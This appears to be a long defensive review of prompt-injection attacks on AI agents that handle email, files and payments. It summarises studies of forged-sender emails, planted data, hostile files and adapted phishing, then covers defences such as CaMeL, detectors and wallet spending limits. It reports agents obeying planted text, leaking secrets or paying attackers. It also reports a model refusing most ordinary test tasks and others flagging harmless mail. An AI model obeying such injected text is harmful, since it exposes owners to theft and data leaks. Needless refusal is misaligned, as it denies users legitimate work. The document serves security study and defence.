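| All | 169 | 10.7% | 16.6% | 27.2% | 27.8% | 29.6% |

Every group-chat attack worked, and these made up 15 of the 18 attacks that succeeded against Claude Opus 4.6. The main cause seems to be OpenClaw's software, which labelled emails and files as tool results but passed messages from any member of a group to the model as if the user had written them. Someone with no permission to message the agent privately could therefore give it orders in a shared group. Choosing a better model doesn't fix this, but changing the software might. Bankr made a similar mistake when it treated Grok's replies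 as orders from the wallet's owner.

Files were more dangerous than emails for four of the five models, although both contained the same ten styles of attack. GLM-5 followed the hostile instructions in 3 of the 50 emails and 25 of the 50 files. In the files, the hostile text was in a to-do list that the agent read while carrying out an ordinary request, so the model may have treated it as part of the task. A stranger would first have to get such a file onto the agent's computer, which is easier if the agent automatically saves attachments.

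Zhao and colleagues then added an input filter and fixed rules that blocked risky actions or held them for a person to review. No attack succeeded against GPT-5.3-Codex with these defences in place, and the defences interrupted only 1% of 899 actions during ordinary work. However, the researchers had written seven of the rules for the resources in this test, so other attacks might succeed.

### Who the email seems to come from

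In *CLAWSAFETY*, Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found much higher success rates for attacks by email, from 45% with Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 75% with GPT-5.1. They tested five models on OpenClaw in simulated workplaces such as a clinic and a finance department. They ran each of the 120 cases three times and used the majority result. An attack counted as successful if the agent fully completed the harmful action, which the test system intercepted before it could affect anyone outside.

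The hostile emails in this test used forged addresses of trusted colleagues and reached the agent after more than 40 rounds of ordinary work. The researchers had also refined the attacks beforehand. The results therefore measure how agents handle a well-informed impostor, not a typical email from a stranger.

While developing the attacks, Wei and colleagues noticed that success depended heavily on who the sender appeared to be. Requests that appeared to come from the user's direct manager worked best. Agents were more cautious with requests from the chief financial officer, treated automated notices as suspicious, and refused every request from an unknown address, however it was worded. The paper gives no rates for these comparisons, so they are weaker evidence than the main results.

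A small experiment with Claude Sonnet 4.6 supports the same conclusion. The researchers placed five marked secrets in each of eight cases. The agent leaked all 40 when its files named the user's colleagues, but only 19 when the files gave job titles instead, which made it harder to match the sender to a known person.

The refusals benefit an agent that receives email from strangers, but they make the sender's identity more important. Sender authentication can detect a forged company address, but not a message from a colleague's hijacked mailbox.

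In test cases designed to make agents forward credentials or delete files, GPT-5.1 did so 60% to 63% of the time, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 never did. But Sonnet accepted a false destination, such as an attacker's bank details, or altered a configuration file in 30% to 35% of the cases designed to make it do so.

Attack success also varies with the agent framework. Email attacks on Sonnet succeeded 45% of the time on OpenClaw, 58% on NemoClaw and 63% on Nanobot, so a model's results on one framework may not apply to another.

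### Hostile files in ordinary work

Agents often have to search hundreds of documents, any of which could carry an instruction. *APEX-Harm* (Yang, Bibi and colleagues, 2026) tested each of 12 models on 180 tasks in banking, law and consulting. Each task included 115 to 328 files, along with email, a calendar and chat. The attacker was an insider who could change shared files, so the results don't directly apply to attacks by strangers.

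Claude Opus 5 had the lowest overall attack success rate, 8%, followed by Claude Sonnet 5 with 20%. Gemini 3.8 Flash had the highest average score for its work, 0.877 out of 1, but 33% of attacks on it succeeded, so an owner can't assume that an agent that does good work has resisted attacks.

Yang and colleagues also recorded whether the agent had read the hostile text. An agent that never opens the file will pass the test even if it would have obeyed the text. In the hardest cases, the user asked the agent to run a program without knowing that an attacker controlled it. Those attacks succeeded 73% to 84% of the time on average. Distrusting strangers' instructions gives an agent little protection in these cases, because the instruction to run the program comes from the user.

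*INFUSE* (2026) found that GPT-5 often treated instructions planted in files as preliminary steps in the user's task and carried them out along with the rest, which suggests one reason why models obey such instructions. GPT-5 completed the user's task in 94.3% of the runs with an attack, so the owner would usually have received the expected result.

Attacks carried in business documents can be especially effective. In *When the Spec Sheet Lies* (2026), hostile documents succeeded in 65.1% of 3,000 trials on industrial tasks such as customs classification and procurement. Attacks that falsified information were the most successful in every task, and they worked in 74% of procurement trials, which is worrying for agents that buy things.

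### Phishing emails adapted to the model

Old phishing emails are no longer a useful test. *AgentPhishing* (Tan, Li and Zhao, 2026) tested six models as inbox assistants on emails from public collections. The models caught every phishing email and complied with none. They may have seen these emails or similar ones in training.

The researchers then tested each model with new emails adapted to it. The emails contained only plausible workplace requests for things like passwords, with no fake system messages or orders to ignore earlier instructions.

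| Model | Adapted phishing emails caught | Unsafe responses |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 100% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 100% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 45% | 9% |
| Grok 4.20 | 17% | 25% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 17% | 58% |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 0% | 83% |

The percentages are imprecise because each model received only about a dozen of these phishing emails. The test scored the actions the models chose and the replies they drafted, so no secret left a mailbox.

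Tan and colleagues tested nine more models with emails that had not been tailored to those models. On one set of emails, four models caught fewer than 10% of the phishing emails and gave unsafe responses to at least 45%. All four were older or smaller models, such as GPT-5 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. The other five, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 4.8, caught at least 91%. Owners who choose a cheap model to sort their mail may be taking a much larger risk.

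The detection scores make cautious models look better than they are, because archiving or ignoring an email counts as catching it. In the same set, Claude Opus 4.8 caught all 11 phishing emails but treated all nine harmless ones the same way. Across all seven sets, GPT-5.6 caught all 82 phishing emails and never responded unsafely, but it also reported 20 of the 58 harmless emails as phishing. A business that used it to handle email could miss genuine invoices.

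### Planted instructions and planted data

An attacker can plant an instruction for the agent to do something its owner didn't ask for, or plant false data that the agent uses when carrying out its owner's request. In *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) study one form of planted data, in which an attacker's text passes for information from trusted software.

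Suppose Priya asks her assistant to pay any invoice that her finance director has approved by email. A stranger sends an invoice containing text that the assistant mistakes for a separate approval email from the director. The assistant then follows Priya's instruction and pays the stranger.

The paper expresses the difference formally. Let *I* be the instructions, *T* the trusted data (such as the sender's address recorded by the mail software) and *U* the untrusted data (such as the body of an email). The attacker can add text *A* only to *U*. In slightly simplified notation, where *M* is the model's output, the two attacks succeed when:

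- Planted instruction: *M*(*I*, *T*, *U* + *A*) ≈ *M*(*I* + *A*, *T*, *U*)
- Planted data: *M*(*I*, *T*, *U* + *A*) ≈ *M*(*I*, *T* + *A*, *U*)

The model behaves as if the attacker's text were part of the instructions in one case and part of the trusted data in the other. Training a model to ignore instructions in outside material protects the boundary between *I* and everything else, but doesn't teach it to separate *T* from *U*. The model also can't ignore all data, because it needs the sender, the amount and the account number to pay an invoice.

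Choi and colleagues tested a GPT-5.2 agent in AgentDojo, a widely used simulation of office, banking and travel tasks. Only 0.2% of 935 planted instructions succeeded, compared with 49.1% of 108 attacks that used planted data. A detector built to find planted instructions flagged none of the 108. One defence stopped all 108 by strictly tracking where each piece of data came from, but it reduced the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed from 86.5% to 36.5%.

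The problem also affects models other than GPT-5.2. The researchers tested six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google without the rest of the agent's software. The models returned the attacker's data in 31% to 43% of tests with structured records, such as emails and calendar entries, and in 33% to 100% of tests with web pages.

Asking the user for approval may not help. Three coding agents asked before acting on planted data, but they cited the same false data as their reason, so a user would probably have agreed.

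Wei and colleagues found a related weakness in Claude Sonnet 4.6 when they gave it three web pages with the same design and target data. The model detected the attack in the two pages that contained commands, but treated a false statement of fact on the third as true. Three cases are weak evidence, though they are consistent with the larger result.

Developers could also train models to distinguish trusted from untrusted data. For a payment, they can avoid relying on the model's interpretation. In Priya's case, ordinary code could check with the mail server whether the director had sent an approval.

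### The argument that agents will always be vulnerable

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026), in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, argue that better training cannot eliminate prompt injection. They extend contextual integrity, a theory of privacy, to actions. The theory holds that whether sharing information is appropriate depends on the context, including who sends it, who receives it and on what authority. Similarly, whether paying a refund is appropriate depends on whether the department head approved it.

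The argument then has three steps:

1. An attacker can make a false claim that would justify the action if it were true, such as "the department head has approved this refund".
2. If the agent can't verify the claim, an honest request and a fraudulent one can look identical.
3. The agent must therefore be equally likely to act in both cases. If it pays with probability *q*, it falls for the fraud with probability *q* and refuses the honest request with probability 1 − *q*.

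An agent that pays 90% of such requests will pay 90% of the fraudulent ones and refuse 10% of the honest ones. If it pays only 10%, the figures are reversed. The two error rates add up to 100%, so training cannot reduce both.

The proof is sound, but it assumes that the agent faces two situations it can't tell apart. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian acknowledge that the proof doesn't establish whether a particular agent will face such a pair, because that depends on what the agent can verify. If it can look up approvals in a database that strangers can't edit, the honest and fraudulent refunds no longer look the same. An agent that refuses every claim it can't verify will turn down some honest requests, but it won't fall for this kind of attack. The title therefore overstates the theorem, which shows a trade-off rather than certain defeat.

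The same reasoning applies to a human clerk. It suggests that an owner should give the agent reliable ways to check claims instead of waiting for a model with perfect judgement.

The paper tested a model without such checks, an email assistant running Claude Sonnet 4.6 that was told only to read and summarise emails. The attacks tried to make it send one. Ordinary hostile emails worked in 0.67% of 150 scenarios, but an attacker that adapted its emails succeeded in 96.7%. This attacker had up to 45 attempts per scenario and knew the assistant's system prompt, meaning the developer's standing instructions. Repetition alone doesn't explain the gap, since 45 independent attempts at 0.67% would succeed at least once only about 26% of the time. The best emails, unchanged, also worked on GPT-5.4 in 63.3% of scenarios and on Gemini 3 Pro in 92.6%.

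Simple attacks now rarely work on good models. In *Silent Failures in Agentic Security Evaluation*, Shaw (2026) found that only one of 43 planted instructions succeeded against GPT-5.6 without any added defence. This is progress, since many attackers will send the same crude message to everyone, but it doesn't show that agents can resist plausible claims they can't check.

Claude Sonnet 5's perfect score on adapted phishing emails is better evidence against a pessimistic reading, because the attacker in that test also learned from the model's responses. But those emails asked for secrets, and an assistant can almost always refuse to share secrets by email without harming its owner, while an agent whose job is to pay invoices can't refuse every invoice.

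An explicit rule from the owner can prevent some failures. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian tested 100 emails that combined a request the agent was allowed to carry out with one it wasn't. GPT-5.4 contacted an outsider without permission in 34% of cases. When the owner stated that messages to outsiders needed approval, the rate fell to zero. The same rule reduced GPT-5.2's rate from 65% to 12%.

### Why a single success rate misleads

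Published attack success rates range from below 1% to above 90%, partly because researchers count different things. Shaw scored the same 258 recorded attacks in two ways. Counting every run in which the agent used the tool the attacker wanted, even if only for the owner's task, gave a success rate of 21.7%. Counting only the runs in which the agent also used the tool as the attacker intended gave 1.2%. *INFUSE* reports a smaller gap, with an average rate of 19.6% when a model judged the results and 15.4% when fixed checks did.

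Shaw audited an earlier benchmark and found that 39 of its 43 hostile items had never reached the agent, though the benchmark counted all 43 as attempts. One model's reported success rate of 62.8% fell to zero in the corrected test.

Small samples can make an agent look safer than it is. *DefenseComposer* (2026) notes that no successful attacks in 40 runs is compatible with a true success rate of up to 8.8%, at a standard 95% confidence limit. In LivePI, none of the 50 file-based attacks on Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded, which by the same formula is compatible with a rate of up to 7.1%. That limit applies only if real attacks resemble the ones in the test.

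Average success rates also mix the results of skilled and unskilled attackers. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (He and Zharmagambetov, 2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 people made 272,000 attempts against 13 models. Overall, 3.2% of attempts succeeded. Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Some strategies worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios, and an attacker who reuses one of these may succeed much more often than the average.

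A test attacker may also be better prepared for some models than others. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes an automated attacker, built by the security company Gray Swan, that had trained against Claude models. The report therefore advises caution in comparing models, because other companies' models could look safer only because the attacker had trained less against them.

In *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026) found that attacks developed on small open models did not transfer to GPT-5. Attacks developed against GPT-5 itself succeeded about 5% of the time, or about 30% when the researchers counted a success in any of four attempts. With a 5% success rate, at least one of four attempts would succeed in at most 20% of cases, so the two figures must also differ in some other way.

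Repeated attempts raise an attacker's chance of success. Suppose an agent falls for 1% of hostile emails and each attempt is independent. Its chance of resisting 100 in a row is 0.99^100, or about 37%, so an attacker who sends 100 has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. To keep that chance below 5%, the agent would have to fall for no more than about one email in 2,000.

Real attempts are often not independent. An agent that has resisted an email once will probably resist an identical copy, so sending the same email 100 times may achieve little. But the attacker can vary the email or send it to 100 different agents. Address poisoning on Ethereum was profitable with one success in 10,000 attempts, and an email costs far less to send than a transfer.

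## Screening incoming items before an agent acts on them

An attacker who can vary a message and resend it will eventually find a version that the model misjudges. Owners can also use ordinary software to keep some items from reaching the model, and developers can build the agent so that a stranger's text can't determine its actions. Filters that search for planted instructions help too, but they make too many mistakes to be the main defence.

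### Six rules for intake

Each of these rules follows from a documented case. Software has to apply them before the model reads the item, because a model already following a stranger's instructions may ignore the rules.

1. Refuse unknown file types by default. Macro attacks flourished while Office's protection was optional and nearly disappeared once it was the default. An agent that handles invoices may need only PDFs and plain text, so its owner can permit those and refuse the rest. The software should check a file's contents as well as its name, since the PDFs in the FORCEDENTRY attack had names ending in ".gif".
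2. Open files in isolation. FORCEDENTRY worked because the phone opened those files in a process with too few restrictions. A disposable process without network access, passwords or keys can extract the text and pass on nothing else. This contains malicious code, but a hostile instruction survives as text.
3. Keep unaccepted invitations and unknown tokens out of the model's context. The title of an invitation was enough to hijack Gemini, and a token's name is free text too.
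4. Never take a payee from the transaction history. Address poisoning works by putting false entries there. The payee should come from a list that only the owner can edit.
5. Let possession of a token grant nothing until the owner accepts it. By most accounts, an unrequested NFT widened the privileges of Grok's wallet before the theft.
6. Record the source of everything written to memory. ElizaOS saved a stranger's invented conversation and later paid the stranger because of it. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for companies, similarly advises them to confirm that stored context "cannot silently redirect sensitive actions".

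These rules keep out items the agent doesn't need, but they don't help with a supplier's invoice, which the agent has to read to do its job.

### One model to read and another to act

*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) starts from the principle that once an agent has taken in untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger any consequential action. It describes six designs that enforce this to different degrees, all of which make the agent somewhat less flexible.

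The best-known defence is the dual-model design, which Willison proposed in 2023. A privileged model receives the owner's request and can use tools. It never reads outside text, which goes instead to a quarantined model that has no tools. Ordinary software, called the orchestrator, carries values between the two models.

Suppose Priya asks her agent to pay the printer's latest invoice. The quarantined model reads the invoice and returns the amount, which the orchestrator stores under the name AMOUNT. The privileged model can then order a payment of AMOUNT to the printer without seeing the number, which the orchestrator fills in just before payment. If the invoice contains a planted instruction, only the quarantined model reads it, and that model can't pay anyone.

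The quarantined model can still return a false answer. If Priya's agent uses that model to draft a reply, a hostile email could change the draft or hide private data in it. The orchestrator should therefore accept only narrow answers where it can, such as a number, a date or a yes/no, and check them before use.

The other five designs are:

- Action selector. The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never reads the results, so hostile text in the results can't affect it.
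- Plan, then execute. The agent settles its list of actions before reading anything from outside. If Priya asks it to email today's schedule to her boss, a hostile calendar entry can change what the email says, but can't add a second email.
- Map-reduce. A separate model reads each document and gives a restricted answer. To collect the month's invoices, one model per file reports whether the file is an invoice. The worst a hostile file can do is get itself included.
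- Code, then execute. The model writes a whole program before any outside text arrives, and the software runs it.
- Context minimisation. The software deletes text from the context when it is no longer needed. For example, it can turn a customer's question into a database query and remove the question before the model writes its answer.

### How CaMeL tracks the origin of data

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, combines the dual-model design with a program written in advance. The privileged model reads the owner's request and a description of the tools, then writes the program in a restricted form of Python. A custom interpreter runs the program and records which tools and earlier values each new value came from. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks this record against the owner's policies.

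For Priya's payment, the program might:

1. fetch the printer's latest email
2. ask the quarantined model for the amount
3. look up the printer's account number in the supplier list
4. pay the amount to that account.

A policy could require the account number in any payment to come from the supplier list. If the program took it from the email instead, the interpreter would block the payment, however genuine the email seemed. Separating the models without tracking the data is weaker. In Choi and colleagues' tests of planted data, one such design let 25% of attacks through, while CaMeL in its strict mode stopped them all.

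*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) defines CaMeL's basic guarantee as control-flow integrity, meaning that the agent's choice and order of tools stay within a plan based only on trusted information. Outside text can still determine which branch of the plan the agent follows. If Priya's program pays urgent invoices today and others on Friday, a stranger can get paid today by marking an invoice "urgent". Control-flow integrity also doesn't protect values such as the payment amount, so the owner needs policies for those.

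The interpreter can also wrongly keep treating a value as trusted when the value depends indirectly on an untrusted condition. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) attributes part of this problem to Python, whose flexible types and error handling make it hard to prove in advance where information will flow.

The guarantee can also fail when several agents work together, even if each runs CaMeL. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system in which a coordinating agent could call a database agent and a notification agent. They planted an instruction in the database and asked the coordinator to send a colleague a summary of job applicants. The coordinator included the summary in its written request to the notification agent, which treated the whole request as orders from its user and also emailed the applicants' details to an outside address.

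The multi-CaMeL defence sends instructions and data between agents through separate channels. The interpreter blocks any instruction that depends on a tool's output, so an agent can pass on a stranger's words as data but can't turn them into an instruction.

### The cost in completed tasks

Peters-Gill and colleagues tested both versions on office, banking, messaging and travel tasks, with 949 attacks per model. CaMeL reduced the average attack success rate from 12.9% to 0.2%, and multi-CaMeL reduced it to zero. Both also reduced the share of ordinary tasks that the agents completed:

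| Model | Successful attacks, no CaMeL | Successful attacks, CaMeL | Tasks completed, no CaMeL | Tasks completed, CaMeL | Tasks completed, multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 86.6% | 73.2% | 66.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% | 91.1% | 84.4% | 84.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 78.4% | 38.1% | 24.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 76.3% | 42.3% | 26.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% | 27.8% | 13.4% | 7.2% |

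Claude Fable 5 refused 52 of the 97 ordinary tasks, perhaps because it associated the test with attacks. Its completion rates in the table cover only the other 45.

Most of the lost tasks failed because the agent had to commit to a plan before seeing the data. Stronger models write better plans, so they lose fewer tasks. But the loss also depends on the type of task. On a set of industrial maintenance tasks, CaMeL lowered GPT-5.5's success rate by only about 5 percentage points and Claude Fable 5's by about 21.

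GPT-5.5 resisted every attack without CaMeL, so on this test an owner who added CaMeL would lose 13 points for no measurable gain. The test understates CaMeL's value because the attacks were not adapted to the model, and CaMeL's protection doesn't depend on the model recognising the attack.

*AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested ten defences against an attacker that could revise each attack up to six times but saw only how often it had succeeded. At most 1.8% of attacks got past CaMeL, one of the ten, on any of the five models tested. But agents completed only 26% to 53% of ordinary tasks with CaMeL, compared with 63% to 90% without it. The models were mostly small or older, so the drop would probably be smaller for the strongest current ones.

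ROPE, another defence in the same test, checks whether sensitive values such as a payee can be traced back to the user. It reduced performance less, by at most 7 points on the three models in the main comparison. On GPT-4o mini it let through 4.4% of the adapted attacks, while CaMeL stopped them all. Several of the researchers who ran the test also designed ROPE, so an independent test would be useful.

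The owner's wording also affects how often attacks succeed. With no defence, adapted attacks on GPT-4o mini succeeded 32% of the time when the user's request was complete, such as a request to change an address that included the new address. The rate rose to 61% when the user named the action but left details to outside text, as in "pay the bill in this file", and to 79% when the user left the action itself open, as in "do everything on this list". Paying invoices normally belongs to the middle group, but an owner can bring it closer to the safest group by keeping account numbers in a supplier list.

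### Meta's Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) is a quick way to check a design before building it. Until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, Meta recommends that an agent have no more than two of these properties in one session:

- A: it processes untrustworthy input
- B: it has access to sensitive systems or private data
- C: it can change something or communicate with the outside.

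An agent that needs all three should work under supervision, such as a person approving its actions. The rule extends Willison's "lethal trifecta", which is about data leaks, to harmful actions such as payments.

An agent that pays emailed invoices has all three properties. Its owner could remove A by accepting email only from trusted senders, or restrict C by having a person approve each payment. Removing B would make the agent safe, but it could no longer reach the company's money to pay invoices.

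Another option is to have one agent read the invoices and another, in a separate session, pay them. This works if the first agent passes on only checked values, as in the dual-model design. If it passes on whole emails, the split adds little protection, because the paying agent still reads the untrusted text.

Meta gives no test results for the rule. It cautions that a design can satisfy the rule and still fail, for example if a user approves a warning without reading it. A trusted sender's mailbox may also have been hijacked.

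### Detectors and their error rates

A detector reads each item and estimates whether it contains an attack. *Prompt Injection Detection for Email Agents Through Attack Chain Modeling* (Hashmi, Patel and Yin, September 2026) describes a detector for email agents. It combines signals including the words in the email, fixed rules, and a check on whether the email calls for an action that the user didn't request. Other parts of the detector estimate how far an attack would get, from evading defences to making the agent send the content the attacker wants to the address the attacker chose.

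The researchers tested the detector at two settings. The strict setting falsely flagged 2.06% of 339 harmless texts that resemble attacks, but caught only 2.33% of the attacks in one collection published by Nvidia. The setting meant for human review caught all of them, but falsely flagged 27.73% of the harmless texts. Five older detectors, adjusted to similar false-alarm rates, caught none of the Nvidia attacks.

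The strict setting did much better on another collection, so its performance depends heavily on the type of attack. The researchers also found that standard tests overstate how well detectors work. Accuracy fell sharply when they trained detectors on attacks from the first phase of a public contest and tested them on attacks from the second.

One study concludes that the later stages of an attack are easier to predict, because its F1 score for predicting whether an email would reach the attacker's chosen address stayed at 0.94 out of 1 on the newer attacks. But F1 can be high simply because most of the examples are positive. A measure without that flaw gave 0.63, where 0.5 is guessing. Payments require less prediction, because code can compare the payee with the owner's list.

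GPT-4.1 mini, an ordinary language model asked to judge each text, did better overall. It caught 75% of the Nvidia attacks with a false-alarm rate of 1.47%. It costs more to run, and an attacker can try to deceive it as well as the agent.

Filters may still suit agents with little power to do harm. In *The Devil is in the Context* (2026), 17.5% of newly generated attacks succeeded without a defence. PromptArmor, which uses a language model to clean the input, reduced the success rate to 7.5%, and the agent still completed 90% of its tasks. CaMeL reduced the rate to 2.5%, but the agent completed only 27.5% of its tasks. Every published rate is a multiple of 2.5%, which suggests about 40 cases, so the two defences may differ by only two successful attacks.

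Filters also perform worse against attacks adapted to them. Ma and colleagues found that a filter called PIGuard stopped every standard attack on GPT-4o mini, but 28% of the adapted ones succeeded.

### What the error rates mean for a day's mail

Suppose an agent receives 1,000 items a day and 10 are hostile. A filter that catches 95% of hostile items will miss one every two days on average. If it also blocks 2% of harmless items, it will block about 20 of the other 990. Only about a third of the items it blocks will be hostile, because harmless items are far more common.

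The results from Hashmi and colleagues show how far real detectors can be from this example:

| Detector | Hostile items missed per day | Good items stopped per day | Share of stopped items that are hostile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented filter (95% caught, 2% false alarms) | 0.5 | 20 | 32% |
| Email detector, strict setting | 9.8 | 20 | 1% |
| Email detector, review setting | 0 | 275 | 4% |
| GPT-4.1 mini as judge | 2.5 | 15 | 34% |

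These figures are rough because they assume that all the attacks resemble Nvidia's and that all the harmless mail resembles attacks. Ordinary mail would probably cause fewer false alarms.

A hostile item that the filter misses causes a loss only if the agent's model obeys it. If the model obeys 2% of the hostile emails it reads and the filter misses one every two days, about one attack will succeed every 100 days, which is far too many for an agent that can empty an account. The real rate could be higher, because an email subtle enough to pass the filter may also be more likely to deceive the model.

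### One day's intake for an agent that pays invoices

Suppose Priya's agent has a company mailbox, a calendar and a wallet, and five unusual items arrive on the same day.

The first is an unknown token that seems to be worth $9,000. Code compares its contract address with Priya's list, finds no match and leaves the token out of everything the model reads. The code also leaves it out of the company's balance, so the agent can't mistake it for income. Priya doesn't need to do anything.

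Next, a $40,000 invoice with new bank details arrives from the printer's real email address. It contains no planted instruction, so sender authentication and an injection detector may both pass it. The quarantined model extracts the amount, invoice number and account number. Code compares the account number with the one in the supplier list and holds the payment because they differ. OpenAI's guide describes an employee making the same comparison with the purchase order and vendor record. Priya then phones the printer on the number she already has. If the change is genuine, she edits the list herself.

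A stranger's invitation to a "supplier meeting" stays out of the calendar data that the agent reads. Priya can see it in her own inbox and accept it if she recognises the sender. The agent's email software also has to leave out the invitation message, or the same text will reach the model through email.

The fourth item is a password-protected file, with the password in the email. The scanner can't inspect it, and letting the agent enter the password would defeat the purpose of scanning. The software refuses the file and sends a fixed reply asking for an ordinary PDF, which may delay a genuine supplier by a day. No model writes the reply, so the email can't influence its wording.

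The last item is a membership NFT for the payment service that the agent uses. Even if the NFT is hidden from the model, the service can find it on the public ledger and automatically raise the wallet's limits. Unless the service waits for Priya to claim the membership, she should choose a different service or move the NFT to another wallet.

Only the changed bank details take much of Priya's time, and they are the item most likely to cost her company $40,000.

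### Whether strict intake turns away new customers

A shop needs new customers, who are strangers to it. They may send unusual files, and they won't always wait for a person to approve a reply. If the screening rules block their messages, the agent seems to lose much of its value.

But most of the rules let anyone write and only limit what a stranger's message can cause. A quarantined model can read an enquiry from anyone and extract the product and quantity, and ordinary code can then reply with the price from the catalogue. Selling to a stranger is also less risky than paying one, because the shop only has to confirm that the correct payment has arrived. Most businesses have far fewer new suppliers than new customers, so they rarely need to make a phone call like Priya's.

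The objection does count against accepting email only from trusted senders, which is one way to satisfy Meta's rule. A shop can instead accept email from anyone and have a person check payments and sensitive replies.

The objection is strongest when the outside text has to determine the action. For example, an agent can't choose between a refund, a replacement and an apology before reading the complaint. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues think such cases should be very rare for an email and calendar assistant. The losses Peters-Gill and colleagues measured suggest that agents need to change their plans more often than that, at least across a wider range of tasks.

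A developer can partly solve this by writing the possible outcomes into the plan, such as a refund of up to $50, a replacement, or a referral to a person. A dishonest customer could still talk the agent into a $50 refund, as some already do with human staff, but could not get $5,000.

None of these evaluations measures how many customers a business loses by asking them to resend a file. An owner can get some idea by reviewing the legitimate items the rules block in the first month, and can then allow the file types that customers use.

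## Limits on what an agent can sign

No screening stops every hostile item, and a model will obey some of those that get through. The owner can still limit the loss by restricting what the agent's wallet will sign. These restrictions have to hold even when the agent is trying to pay a thief, so they can't depend on the agent's judgement or on instructions in its prompt.

The most reliable arrangement keeps the private key away from the agent. *x402 agent spending controls*, from the wallet company Fireblocks, describes an agent that holds neither the key nor the spending limits. The agent asks Fireblocks to sign each payment, and Fireblocks first applies the limits the owner has set. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) also recommends placing hard limits as close to the wallet as possible. It lists spending caps, approved recipients, permitted assets, time windows and a way to revoke the agent's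 permission in an emergency.

### Caps and budgets

A cap on each payment does not limit the total. Suppose Priya lets her agent pay up to $200 at a time, and a thief persuades it by email to send money. The thief can keep asking, and after 40 payments of $200, $8,000 will be gone. If Priya adds a daily budget of $1,000, the wallet blocks the sixth payment that day. But if nobody notices for a week, the thief can still take $7,000, so the right budget depends on how often somebody checks the account.

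The simplest budget is a wallet that contains little money. Papper, in *Announcing Cloudflare Wallets*, points out that an owner can worry less about an agent with $10 than about one with $1,000. Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, plans to give each agent its own wallet with an allowance, a list of approved merchants and a maximum payment. When an agent reaches its limit, a person will be able to raise it or approve extra money. According to InfoQ's *Cloudflare Wallets Arrives Late to x402* (August 2026), customers could reserve a name but not yet make payments.

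An agent can exceed its budget if it requests several payments simultaneously. Suppose Priya's agent has $200 left for the day and requests five payments of $200 at once. If the software checks all five before deducting any, each one fits the budget and $1,000 leaves the wallet. InfoQ noted that Cloudflare had not published how its allowance would handle this.

The remedy is to reserve the money before approving the payment. *Provable Authority* (2026), a proposed system for checking who may authorise a transaction, does this in one indivisible step, so two requests can't both claim the same remaining money. An owner who runs several copies of an agent also needs a single budget shared by all of them, as Base's *call a paid service* advises developers.

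If a $1,000 daily budget resets at midnight, a thief can take $1,000 just before midnight and another $1,000 just after. *AESP* (2026), a proposed payment protocol for agents, avoids this with rolling daily, weekly and monthly totals that include pending payments. But if an agent has several policies under this protocol, a payment needs to satisfy only one of them. A forgotten emergency policy with a $10,000 limit would allow a $10,000 payment despite Priya's $200 cap.

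Caps can also fail because software counts tokens in tiny units whose value differs from token to token. In the payment tools of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, a per-payment cap set for one token leaves payments in other tokens uncapped. If the owner doesn't name a token, the cap applies to the raw number of units. One USDC is a million units, while one WETH, a token that tracks ether, is 10^18. A cap of 10^17 units therefore limits a payment in WETH to 0.1 WETH but allows a payment of 100 billion USDC. Setting the cap in dollars, as Bankr now does, avoids this.

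### What an allowlist leaves open

A recipient allowlist stops payments to a thief's address, however convincing the thief's story, but a misled agent can still pay a real supplier twice or pay for goods that never arrive. A spending cap limits the damage from these mistakes, so the two controls work best together.

Preventing such mistakes requires rules that compare payments. InfoQ gives the example of forbidding an agent from paying two vendors for the same thing within an hour. Payment providers generally offer fixed limits and leave rules like this to the developer.

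An allowlist can also approve the right address for the wrong kind of transaction. *Signed, Valid, and Unauthorized* (You, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that is supposed to buy a coffee subscription for up to $25 by Friday. The wallet receives a request to sign a permit (an approval in the form of a signed message) instead of a transfer. The permit names the coffee shop, an amount of 25 USDC and a deadline of Friday, all of which match the owner's instructions.

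But Friday is only the deadline for submitting the permit to the blockchain. Once someone submits it, the approval never expires. The shop, or a thief who steals the shop's key a month later, can send the 25 USDC to any address. The researchers demonstrated this on a test network with a permit for 285.09 USDC. Their simulated attacker submitted the permit at once and took the money 30 days after the owner's authorisation had ended.

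### Permissions that really expire

You et al. define the owner's authorisation, or mandate, as *M* = (*c*, *a*, *Y*, *κ*, [*t*₀, *t*₁]), where *c* is the blockchain, *a* the token, *Y* the set of permitted payees, *κ* the maximum total and [*t*₀, *t*₁] the permitted period. Auth(*σ*) is the set of all sequences of transfers that an attacker could cause with a signed permission *σ*. The permission is safe if all of those sequences stay within the mandate, written Auth(*σ*) ⊆ ⟦*M*⟧.

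The paper proves that a safe permission must fix the recipient, limit the total and restrict when the money can move. Ordinary approvals and permits don't meet these conditions, whatever numbers the owner enters, because the spender chooses where the money goes. USDC also supports a signed transfer that can meet them, because it names the recipient, the amount and the period in which the transfer can take place.

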